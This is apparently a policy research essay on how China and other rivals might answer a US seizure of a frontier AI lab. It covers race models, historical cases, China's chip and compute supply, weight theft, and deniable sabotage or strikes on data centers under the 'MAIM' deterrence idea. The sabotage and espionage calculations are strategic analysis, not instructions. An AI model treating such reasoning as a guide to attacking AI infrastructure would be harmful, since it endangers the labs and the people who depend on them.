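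Secrecy matters most in that middle range, because at low risk restraint fails however briefly progress stays hidden, and at high risk it can survive any delay. If each company's progress stays hidden for a time *L*, a company that secretly abandons restraint gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. When the risk of disaster is a constant 0.9 and the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3, the formula implies that restraint can survive only if *L* is below about 0.6, where 1 is the time a company needs to advance by one unit at full speed.

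Outsiders can now test the models that American labs release and learn much of what those labs have achieved. A seized lab might release nothing for years, which would make *L* much longer. If Washington seized a lab in order to slow down, classifying the lab's work could make it harder for China to slow down in return.

An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), covers the case where one side stops. Stopping is permanent, and the rival learns of it only after a random delay. Until then, the rival cannot distinguish a company that has stopped from one that is still working in secret. In the paper's main example, endless racing can sustain itself if the average delay is longer than 15 units of time, because a company that stopped would lose too much before its rival noticed. If the racing never ends, disaster is eventually certain.

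Faster detection can sometimes keep rivals from stopping. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that each suspect the other is a fanatic who will never stop. In one illustration, each thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If news that a company has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time to reach its rival, on average, two rational companies can still agree to stop at once. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than about 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile. If a seizure let China confirm only slowly that an American lab had halted, it could therefore do less good than Washington expected.

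These results describe rational players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified AI race, and their position and earlier events influenced how often they chose unsafe development. They made fewer unsafe choices when the risk to themselves was very high, but still made some. The analyses were exploratory and the participants were not governments, so the findings offer only modest support for the idea that states gamble when they are behind.

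### The Allied race against a German bomb

During the Second World War, American and British scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The fear was reasonable because German chemists had discovered fission, but Germany never came close to a bomb. Albert Einstein had signed a letter in 1939 urging President Roosevelt to take uranium research seriously. In 1947 he told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

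Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as a case in which uncertainty about a rival led a state to favor speed over safety. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and he privately urged a delay for more calculations and tests. The calculations showed that ignition was very unlikely, but Teller and some colleagues remained uneasy until after the first test, in July 1945.

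The Armstrong formulas show what better intelligence might have changed. If the United States had a capability of 0.8 and Germany 0.1 (both invented figures), with enmity at 1, the Americans would choose a safety level of 0.4 without knowing Germany's capability and 0.7 if they knew it. In this example, secrecy makes the race more dangerous because the leader does not know how far ahead it is.

The formula still cannot represent a specific fear that German physicists might be ahead, because in the private-information case a team's safety depends only on its own capability, its enmity and the number of teams. The Manhattan Project also shows that knowledge alone may not restore caution. Germany surrendered more than two months before the first test, but its defeat did not stop or slow the project. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project went on taking unnecessary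 risks after that defeat was in sight. Germany had given the United States a reason to start the project, but by then the United States wanted the bomb for use against Japan.

Decisiveness fits the early years of the project better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when a bomb would be ready. They greatly increased spending, to 0.4 percent of GDP by 1944. The change is consistent with the model's prediction that states race harder as success depends less on luck, though spending would have risen anyway as the work moved from laboratories to factories.

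### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. Soviet leaders encouraged the belief. In October 1957 Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages." The U.S. Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of the missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 Washington learned that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with 40 for the United States.

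According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Khrushchev hoped the Americans would think they were too far behind to compete and would accept Soviet demands. The plan depended on public information, but he only boasted, so American officials had to guess at Soviet capabilities. They feared their own were relatively low and built missiles quickly. The researchers think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by proving its actual capabilities.

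Later American behavior makes that explanation less convincing. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, so most of the buildup came after Washington discovered its mistake. Officials may have been reluctant to cancel programs they had started, or may have wanted a large lead for its own sake. The highest estimates also came from the Air Force, which would operate many of the new missiles and so had an interest in making the Soviet threat look large.

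The missile gap also fits the models imperfectly. The models describe a race to be first with a new technology that may cause an accident, but much of the missile gap was a contest to build more of a weapon both sides already had.

Emery-Xu and colleagues set the missile gap beside three other cases:

| What rivals could see | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Little | South Africa's secret nuclear weapons: low risk | The missile gap: high risk |
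| A great deal | The race to launch satellites: high risk | Most states under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik 1, in October 1957, showing Americans that the two countries were closer than they had thought. The United States launched its own satellite less than four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to fit its predictions. The missile gap did not exist, and it counts as a large gap only because Americans believed in it.

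If a seized lab stopped publishing, Chinese officials would be in a position like the Americans' in 1957. They would probably hear confident claims from American politicians and alarming estimates from their own agencies. Washington might exaggerate the lab's progress to persuade China that it could not catch up, but an unproven claim could cause the buildup it was meant to prevent.

The Soviet reaction to the Manhattan Project is a reason not to put too much weight on information of any kind. In the race models, both sides already value the prize. But despite what his spies had told him, Stalin did not value the bomb enough to start a crash program until Hiroshima.

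### What the models leave out

Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they fix each state's budget. A state can move resources between safety and speed, but it can't spend ten times as much or stay out of the race. Those choices matter most to whether a seizure would cause a Chinese crash program. Their model also fixes how much each side knows, while real governments choose what to reveal and try to steal their rivals' secrets. A spy who copied a seized lab's model weights would learn the lab's capability and acquire it at the same time, which none of these formal models allows for.

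A state that is losing the race could attack the leader instead of trying to overtake it or accepting defeat. Governments have sometimes used force to stop a rival's weapons program.

Many of the models treat the competitors as alike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the United States and China as identical players who learn to make AI safe at the same fixed rate. That assumption would fail if Washington seized a lab for safety reasons and moved many of its researchers to safety work. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) allows one state to be behind. In their model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, but a capable and very hostile laggard may use it while still behind. China has strong labs, so in this model an increase in its hostility would do more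 harm than the same increase in a weaker rival's.

In the model, enmity is also a fixed number that both sides know. Kydd's trust game is better suited to studying what Beijing would think a seizure was for, because each state in that game has to guess whether the other wants to race at all.

Finally, rivals can bargain. In the model in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcer because each side gains more from keeping it than from breaking it. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. A government that had seized a lab would have discoveries to offer, but it would have to offer them before a long pause made its lead too small or a merger made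 it too large.

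## Whether China or another rival could mount a crash program now

To match a seized American lab, a rival would need chips, electricity, money and researchers. China has plenty of electricity and a large share of the world's AI talent, but its companies are short of advanced chips and have much less to spend than American ones. Chinese labs already train models fairly close to the frontier, so Beijing would start from a stronger position than Stalin had in the race for the atomic bomb in 1945, or Mao in 1955.

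### How far Chinese models trail

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of model capability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, an American model always led the index, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours in November 2026, put the lag at about six and a half months. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most leading Chinese companies release their best models as open weights, but the four-month average also includes open models from other countries.

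Some comparisons make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported a difference of only 2.7 percent, citing Stanford's AI Index. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the underlying scores. They come from Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two unnamed models. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. On Arena's chess-style rating scale, a 39-point lead means people prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

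Arena users may not notice how models differ on the hardest tasks. A joint US-UK assessment found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the latest American models. Beijing's alarm over Mythos was about cyber capabilities, so this gap probably worries it more.

Chinese labs keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI, which would put it about 13 months ahead without distillation. Distillation closes roughly half of that lead. China rejects American accusations that its companies distill models maliciously. If Washington seized a lab and withdrew its models from public use, Chinese labs would have less to distill, so Beijing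 could find it harder to match American work even if the seizure made it more eager to try.

### Chips

Analysts compare stocks of AI chips by converting them into H100s, after an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that China could use the equivalent of 2.8 million, about an eighth of the world total:

| How China gets the compute | Median estimate (H100s) | 90% range |
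|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Renting abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague reached nearly the same total by working backwards from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is higher, at 660,000 through 2025, but its range overlaps with ChinaTalk's. According to the Russian technology site ServerNews, the Institute for Progress later estimated China's total at 4.6 million and expected 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 percent of the compute on American-designed chips.

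China would struggle to replace those American designs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of what Nvidia will produce. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which comes in stacks and feeds data to the processor quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would produce about 1 percent of Nvidia's output through 2028.

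A crash program could do little to ease China's memory chip shortage before the end of the decade. Even in an optimistic scenario for China's memory makers, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch estimates Nvidia will produce in 2028. The Soviet Union faced a similar shortage of uranium in 1945, which slowed Stalin's bomb program but didn't stop it. However, Stalin only had to match a fixed design, whereas China would have to catch up with American chips that keep improving.

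Chinese chips are also harder to use. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers could not complete the training run. Huawei says the chips' software has since improved. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* ("The head of Huawei") reports that DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year and has released tools to help other developers use them.

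The rented chips are some of China's best, and Washington could cut off many of them. On November 16, 2026, it issued a rule requiring licenses for chips going to foreign data centers that give Chinese companies access to more than the computing power of about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's compute but a third of what it can use to train frontier models. Each 10% of rented compute that the rule blocked would set back China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. But companies might abuse the rule's exemption for recommendation systems, and Washington may not enforce the rule.

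Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how much American policy could change the balance of compute. In December 2026 it put American compute at roughly six times what Chinese companies could use. This counts all installed chips, so it isn't comparable with the 16-fold gap in training compute. With strict enforcement, the ratio would double to 12 in 2027. By 2030 it would reach 17 if Chinese chip production grew slowly, or fall to 5 if production grew quickly. With looser rules, the ratio would fall to 5 or 3 by 2030. An American government that seized a lab to race would probably also choose strict enforcement.

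### Electricity, money and researchers

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it can run less efficient chips in larger numbers. One of its largest AI data centers is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate the campus's power capacity at 286 megawatts. They think its roughly 113,000 working chips provide as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, or about 32,000 of its newer B200s. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger.

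*China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a proposed national network in which 80 percent of the chips would be Chinese. The network is projected for 2028, but China may not be able to make enough chips by then. American companies are spending more without a national plan. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five of them would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for China's main technology companies.

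The gap between the labs is just as wide. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese labs, combined. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, though the Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's money. The Wire China reported that a state AI fund was close to investing in DeepSeek, which had not taken outside money before. Beijing could give its labs far more cash, but Chinese chipmakers could not turn the money into chips right away.

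Finding researchers is a smaller problem for China. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees there, and a growing number stay to work. A Chinese AGI project today could recruit from several labs that have already trained competitive models, whereas in 1955 Zhou Enlai had to pull a handful of physicists out of university administration for the nuclear weapons program.

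### How Beijing answered the chip controls of October 2022

The closest recent test of how Beijing responds to US government action against its AI sector began on October 7, 2022, when Washington restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls were meant to limit China's access to the computing power needed for advanced AI, and were never mainly about chips. If Chinese leaders had feared an American bid for AGI, the controls would have been a good occasion to start a crash program of their own.

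Chinese companies reacted first, buying whatever was still legal. Nvidia made slower versions of its chips for the Chinese market, and over the next year customers there bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. Washington banned those in October 2023, and Chinese companies then bought about 1.5 million of a weaker chip, the H20. They also bought from smugglers and used data centers in Southeast Asia.

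China concentrated on making chips at home. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two phases combined. Those phases dated from 2014 and 2019, so a third was due around 2024 anyway, but export controls may have made it larger.

The state also backed an effort to build extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest features on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secretive project in Shenzhen had built a prototype with help from former ASML engineers, and that Huawei was coordinating companies and state institutes across the country. The prototype had not yet made working chips. Reuters described the initiative as about six years old, so it would have begun around 2019, when American pressure had already kept ASML from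 shipping such a machine to China. Epoch doubts that Chinese machines of this kind will contribute much before 2030.

Beijing acted more abruptly in 2025, after Washington banned the H20. Officials began pressing Chinese companies to switch to domestic chips, and kept up the pressure when Washington later allowed sales of the better H200. Huawei now says it outsells Nvidia in China, but *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin* ("Huawei ships more than 100 million Kirin chips"), an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, still put Nvidia ahead in the first half of 2026, with 34 percent of the market to Huawei's 28. Chinese companies also still want American chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Southeast Asia, according to documents the US House disclosed in November 2026.

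The controls strengthened China's existing drive to make its own chips, but they did not lead to a state AGI project in the next four years. A proponent of the spiral model could reply that the drive was itself partly a response to earlier American pressure on Huawei and ASML. The controls are also a limited guide to how China would react to a seizure, because they took away an input that Beijing then tried to replace. A seizure would take away only access to the lab's models, so China might respond by focusing on models instead of chips.

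### The whole-nation system

A crash program would need the kind of mobilization Beijing calls the whole-nation system, which concentrates state, military, academic and company resources on one strategic technology. Officials trace the system to Two Bombs, One Satellite, and the party has promoted a "new" version since 2019. In the 1960s the state employed the scientists and owned the factories, but private companies now have much of the expertise, so the state tries to steer their research and guarantee them customers. Xi chaired a meeting that approved guidelines for the new system on September 6, 2022, a month before the American chip controls. In 2023 the party put a Central Science and Technology Commission above the ministries, much as it had done for the nuclear weapons program in 1962.

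China currently prioritizes chips more than AGI. In October 2025 the party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors, machine tools, advanced materials and several other fields. For AI, the plan emphasizes using the technology across the economy, a policy called AI Plus. According to the Cairo Review, the plan has provisions on government purchases of computing services, leasing of compute, model evaluation, and a national system to monitor compute and direct it where it is needed. Officials designed the monitoring system for ordinary customers, but they could also use it to move compute to an AGI project quickly.

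### Why Beijing might steer its labs rather than seize them

An essay in the Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less reason than Washington to seize a lab because it already has many ways to direct one. It can review a company's data security, register its models, allocate its compute, pair it with state-owned firms or give it administrative guidance. A takeover would also threaten the commercial customers, open research networks and engineers that China's leading labs depend on. If a lab lost its best researchers and spent its time reporting to officials, it could fall behind even with more chips. The essay predicts that the state will build a "strategic exoskeleton" around the companies instead of absorbing them.

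Chinese policy partly supports this view. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy, and official documents on AI discuss pay and the movement of staff between companies and research institutes. The essay also finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, as some American labs are. But Beijing has been willing to hurt its own technology companies. In November 2020 it halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group days before trading was due to begin. Leaders might set aside their concern for private business if they thought national survival was at stake.

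The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider harder measures in five situations:

- A lab or model becomes strategically indispensable while the company resists state guidance.
- A model causes a major safety or political incident, such as a serious cyberattack or widespread unrest.
- China faces a war or acute crisis over Taiwan, a military confrontation with the United States, or sanctions that threaten its compute.
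- American or allied labs cross a dangerous capability threshold while China still relies on private companies whose interests conflict with the state's.
- Chinese labs use offshore data centers, foreign cloud services or foreign ownership in ways that put their compute beyond Beijing's control.

Even then, the state would probably start with tighter licensing, compulsory access for officials and direct instructions, and take formal ownership only if these failed. The essay suggests that the situation involving American capabilities may matter most. A seizure could convince Chinese leaders that an American lab had crossed a dangerous threshold, but they would take over a Chinese lab in response only if they also thought its owners were standing in the way. A company that rushed to match Mythos when asked would give them little reason to take it over. Chinese labs already rent much of their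 best compute abroad, so the concern about offshore data centers may matter sooner.

### What a seizure would change

A seizure might persuade Beijing to concentrate the chips it has, though it would not give China more of them. China has computing power equivalent to 4.6 million H100s. If a tenth of that goes to training frontier models and five labs share it equally, each has the equivalent of about 92,000. A single project with 30 percent of the national total would have nearly 1.4 million, or 15 times as much. ChinaTalk estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025.

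The Institute for Progress figures give a rough idea of what that could achieve. If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months and every doubling counts equally, each doubling adds about three and a quarter months, and 15 times as much compute adds nearly 13. If American labs stopped offering models that China could distill, China would lose about half of that gain. The rest would be roughly enough to close today's gap. But if Washington had merged American labs and quadrupled the compute behind its best model, the American lead would return to about what it is now. These shares are invented, and the method ignores how long it would take to reorganize data centers.

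Pooling the chips would be difficult and disruptive. Huawei and Nvidia chips do not work together easily, and the stock is scattered. Pogled.info's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* ("China will increase its AI computing capacity to 10,000 exaflops"), a Bulgarian article, cites Chinese figures showing 52 centers with more than 10,000 AI chips each. Most chips also serve customers, so giving a large share to one project would slow the AI services that Beijing wants throughout the economy. Chinese leaders' willingness to accept that slowdown would be better evidence of a crash program than any announcement.

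Beijing could also restrict its researchers more tightly. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. After a seizure, Beijing could turn that advice into a ban. A ban would protect Chinese methods, but it would also cut researchers off from foreign conferences and colleagues and might discourage Chinese scientists abroad from coming home.

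Ending open release would be a larger change, because free models have won Chinese companies users around the world and published work lets Chinese labs learn from one another. If Beijing thought it was racing for a decisive advantage, it would have an obvious reason to stop the labs from giving their best models away. American analysts would then lose their main way of measuring how far China lags, and might assume that it had caught up.

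A Chinese project might gain some of the people it needed from the seized lab if security clearance requirements drove out Chinese-born researchers and some returned to China, as the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen did in 1955. They would know which methods fail as well as which work. A Chinese lab could not learn this through distillation, and a few such researchers could save it months of experiments. Washington could reduce the loss by clearing them quickly or giving them well-paid work outside the secure site.

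A public demonstration of AGI might do more to start a Chinese crash program than the takeover itself. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* imagines the United States giving such a demonstration, after which Xi declares a national emergency and China tries to build its own AGI within a year. The essay gives no Chinese evidence for this prediction, but it fits what Stalin did after Hiroshima. Meeting that deadline looks possible if China can keep copying American methods and models at its present pace. It looks much less likely if the seized lab is well guarded and China has to rely on its own chips.

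### Russia

Russia could not match a seized lab with its own resources. Sberbank and Yandex train Russian language models, but neither company is near the frontier. Russian factories cannot make advanced AI chips, Western suppliers stopped selling them to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and many Russian programmers emigrated. Around the start of 2025, President Vladimir Putin told his government and Sberbank to cooperate with China on AI. Russian developers can also build on open Chinese models, so Russia would be worse off if China stopped releasing them. Russia has capable hackers, experienced intelligence services and a large nuclear arsenal, and it would be far more likely to rely on those than to start a crash program.

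## Espionage and sabotage as responses to a seizure

A rival that could not match a seized lab might steal its work or sabotage the lab. A government that is successfully copying the lab's work has good reason to keep the lab running, so sabotage becomes more attractive when theft stops working.

### What spies and competitors already take

Foreign efforts to obtain American AI secrets began long before anyone proposed seizing a lab. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers, intending to benefit China. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models on a huge scale. Anthropic competes with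 these companies and has lobbied for tighter chip controls, so it had an interest in publicizing the accusation.

Neither case involved model weights, which would be more valuable to steal. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a May 2024 report on protecting weights by the research organization RAND, which found that preventing theft by a determined state may be impossible without government help. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call security at most labs "remarkably lax" and think well-resourced states can access the labs' information. None of this proves that a foreign government has stolen a frontier model, though one that had would have good reason to keep it secret.

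### How a seizure would change the incentive to steal

A seizure would probably make the lab's work look more valuable to rivals. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Beijing might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, and then obtain the results through espionage and put the technology to better use. He adds that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control and use AGI built by a private company. They would have less reason to doubt this if the government took over the company.

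Government security would also make the lab harder to steal from. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, mention cutting the project off from outside networks and watching its staff closely. These measures are expensive and may keep talented people away, and they can't remove the risk from insiders, as the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project showed. Katzke and Futerman note that AI scientists' opinions about superintelligence can change unpredictably. A researcher who joined a company to build commercial products might feel differently about keeping its secrets after the government seized it.

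A rival that expected a seizure to tighten security would have a reason to steal first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese intelligence has one way into a lab and can use it only once. This year's model is worth 10 and a theft has a 50 percent chance of success, so the expected gain from stealing now is 5. Next year's model will be worth 20. If the chance of success stays at 50 percent, waiting has an expected gain of 10, so the spies wait. If they expect a seizure to cut that chance to 10 percent, waiting has an expected gain of only 2, so they steal now.

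Americans have debated government control of AI labs in public since 2024, and that debate could prompt a rival to steal a lab's weights before any seizure order is signed. Washington might then seize the lab to protect weights that a rival already had. Officials could reduce this risk by helping the lab improve its security well before they announced anything. The stolen weights would also lose value quickly if jhallard is right about how fast model weights go out of date, though what the thief learned about training methods would stay useful longer.

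A government that stole a model's weights would still need chips to run the model widely and to train its successor, and China is short of them. But a stolen model would let Beijing postpone deciding whether to start a crash program, since it could keep up for a while at much lower cost.

### When a state attacks a rival's program

A preventive attack is an attempt to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict, or to remove a threat altogether, through military force or related means such as cyberattacks. A preemptive attack is an attempt to strike first when the other side is about to attack. Mueller notes that international law may permit a preemptive war but usually not a preventive one.

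As in the earlier comparison of responses to state programs, *p* is the rival's estimate of the program's chance of success and *L* is the rival's loss if it succeeds. Suppose an attack would end the program with probability *q* and has an expected cost of *C*, including the risk of retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile when:

*q* × *p* × *L* > *C*

All the numbers in the table are invented. The loss from an American success stays at 200. The loss from an open strike is 100, which could represent a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war with a loss of 2,000.

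| Situation | *p* | *q* | Expected loss avoided | *C* | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deniable sabotage | 30% | 10% | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Deniable sabotage, lab has stopped training | 5% | 10% | 1 | 2 | No |
| Open strike | 30% | 60% | 36 | 100 | No |
| Open strike, success looks close | 90% | 60% | 108 | 100 | Yes |

Mueller argues that sabotaging AI can make sense even if it will probably fail, because some attacks would take few resources. A state that expects to hide its role also has less to fear from threats of retaliation. But he thinks attacks small enough to conceal may do less damage, so a rival might delay a seized lab's work without stopping it.

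An open strike makes sense only if the rival thinks an American breakthrough is likely and would be disastrous. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think a government might accept the risk of war if it could see that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself. A seizure would make the lab's work look less like ordinary business, though it would not show that its AI was improving itself.

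The formula also assumes that the attacker knows where the program is and what would stop it. If an attack only delayed the program by a year, the attacker would avoid less of the loss, and the Americans would spend that year knowing that someone had attacked them.

### The argument that a bid for dominance invites sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a system of deterrence based on this logic. They argue that rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. If every major power expected this, none could safely make such a bid. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe a state-run project modeled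 on the Manhattan Project would be easy to see and open to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including some that defeated nuclear deterrence, and that rivals could not rely on its promise to be peaceful. In their view, rivals could also interfere, because the largest data centers are hard to hide and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links. Protecting all of this would take time and money away from the research.

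MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence only loosely, because nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reads the forecast as including cyberattacks on data centers and possibly physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure behind frontier training. Iran is a poor guide to whether China would dare to make such strikes on American soil, because the United States could respond with nuclear weapons and Iran could not.

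Jason Ross Arnold points out that outsiders cannot easily observe AI progress and that a sudden advance could surprise them. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr warn that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. In their essay answering critics, Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers exist but attribute them to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened rival could attack without a doctrine. However, they also want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage in self-defense. A rival could use the same norm to justify attacking a seized lab, even if Washington had seized it to make it safer.

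The threshold for an attack is another problem. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that "AGI" is too empty a term to serve as a red line. They propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. David Abecassis objects that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months or years.

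Even with years to react, a rival would have trouble telling when a lab had moved from AI-assisted research to autonomous AI research. AI coding agents already do much of the engineering at leading labs, so the change could be gradual. Satellites can show a new data center but not who or what is designing the experiments inside, and secrecy at a seized lab would hide still more.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a red line can work without being precise. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect because a national blackout would be obvious, while a state might cross a red line on AI without its rivals noticing.

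A rival state could treat a seizure as its red line for sabotage, even if no government had named it as one in advance. The seizure would happen on a specific date, probably in public, and officials in Beijing would understand that the situation had changed. A rival that had struggled to define a threshold might decide that a seizure was close enough to one. It could then sabotage a lab that was still years from superintelligence, or one that had just stopped training.

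Rehman and his colleagues also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its program loses about as much as a state whose program is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100 to the United States and there is a 90 percent chance that rivals would stop the project. Giving up is worth 0 and continuing is worth 10 on average, so Washington continues. It would give up only if sabotage did enough harm beyond ending the program. That additional harm would have to exceed about 11 if the chance of sabotage is 90 percent, or 100 if the chance is 50 percent.

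Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue. The threat could push that state toward less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These would be real benefits, but they would make a race slower and perhaps safer rather than prevent it.

A country weaker than China might find the case for preventive war more compelling. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which has little AI development of its own to fall back on. If Russia lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting work on them, it might prefer war to living under an American monopoly.

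### Whether a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman say the case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. They say it also assumes that states understand this and act rationally to survive. But if both assumptions are true, an American project would look like a threat to China's existence, and China might attack it.

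They describe a dilemma for any such project. If spies can steal its work, rivals keep up and the United States gains little from racing. If spies cannot, rivals may turn to force. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war:

- Rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they are not racing, and the United States has no reason to race against them.
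- Washington hides how far it has got. They consider this unlikely because a project would need so much energy, construction and staff.
- Rivals think they may win. But then the race is so close that nobody has time to be careful.

A project that survived espionage and sabotage would still face two dangers. Only very rapid progress would produce a decisive advantage, and rapid progress leaves little time to work out how to control the system. If the government did control it, the few people in charge would have enough power to escape the checks of American democracy.

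The first way out is more promising than Katzke and Futerman allow. A rival that does not understand superintelligence today may understand it in three years, and a government might race to finish before then. The dilemma about theft also leaves out intermediate outcomes. If spies obtained a seized lab's models a year late, they would keep China from falling hopelessly behind without erasing the American lead. China might then have too much to lose from a war to start one.

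Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. This is the same structure as the basic case of Kydd's game. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to a state that races alone. With those payoffs restraint would be best whatever the other side did, which contradicts their description, so the two numbers are probably the wrong way round. With the numbers swapped, and *p* now standing for the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is the better choice when:

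10*p* ≥ 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* ≥ 1/9

A state would need only about 11 percent confidence in its rival. This fits the claim that even far from perfect verification could make cooperation possible.

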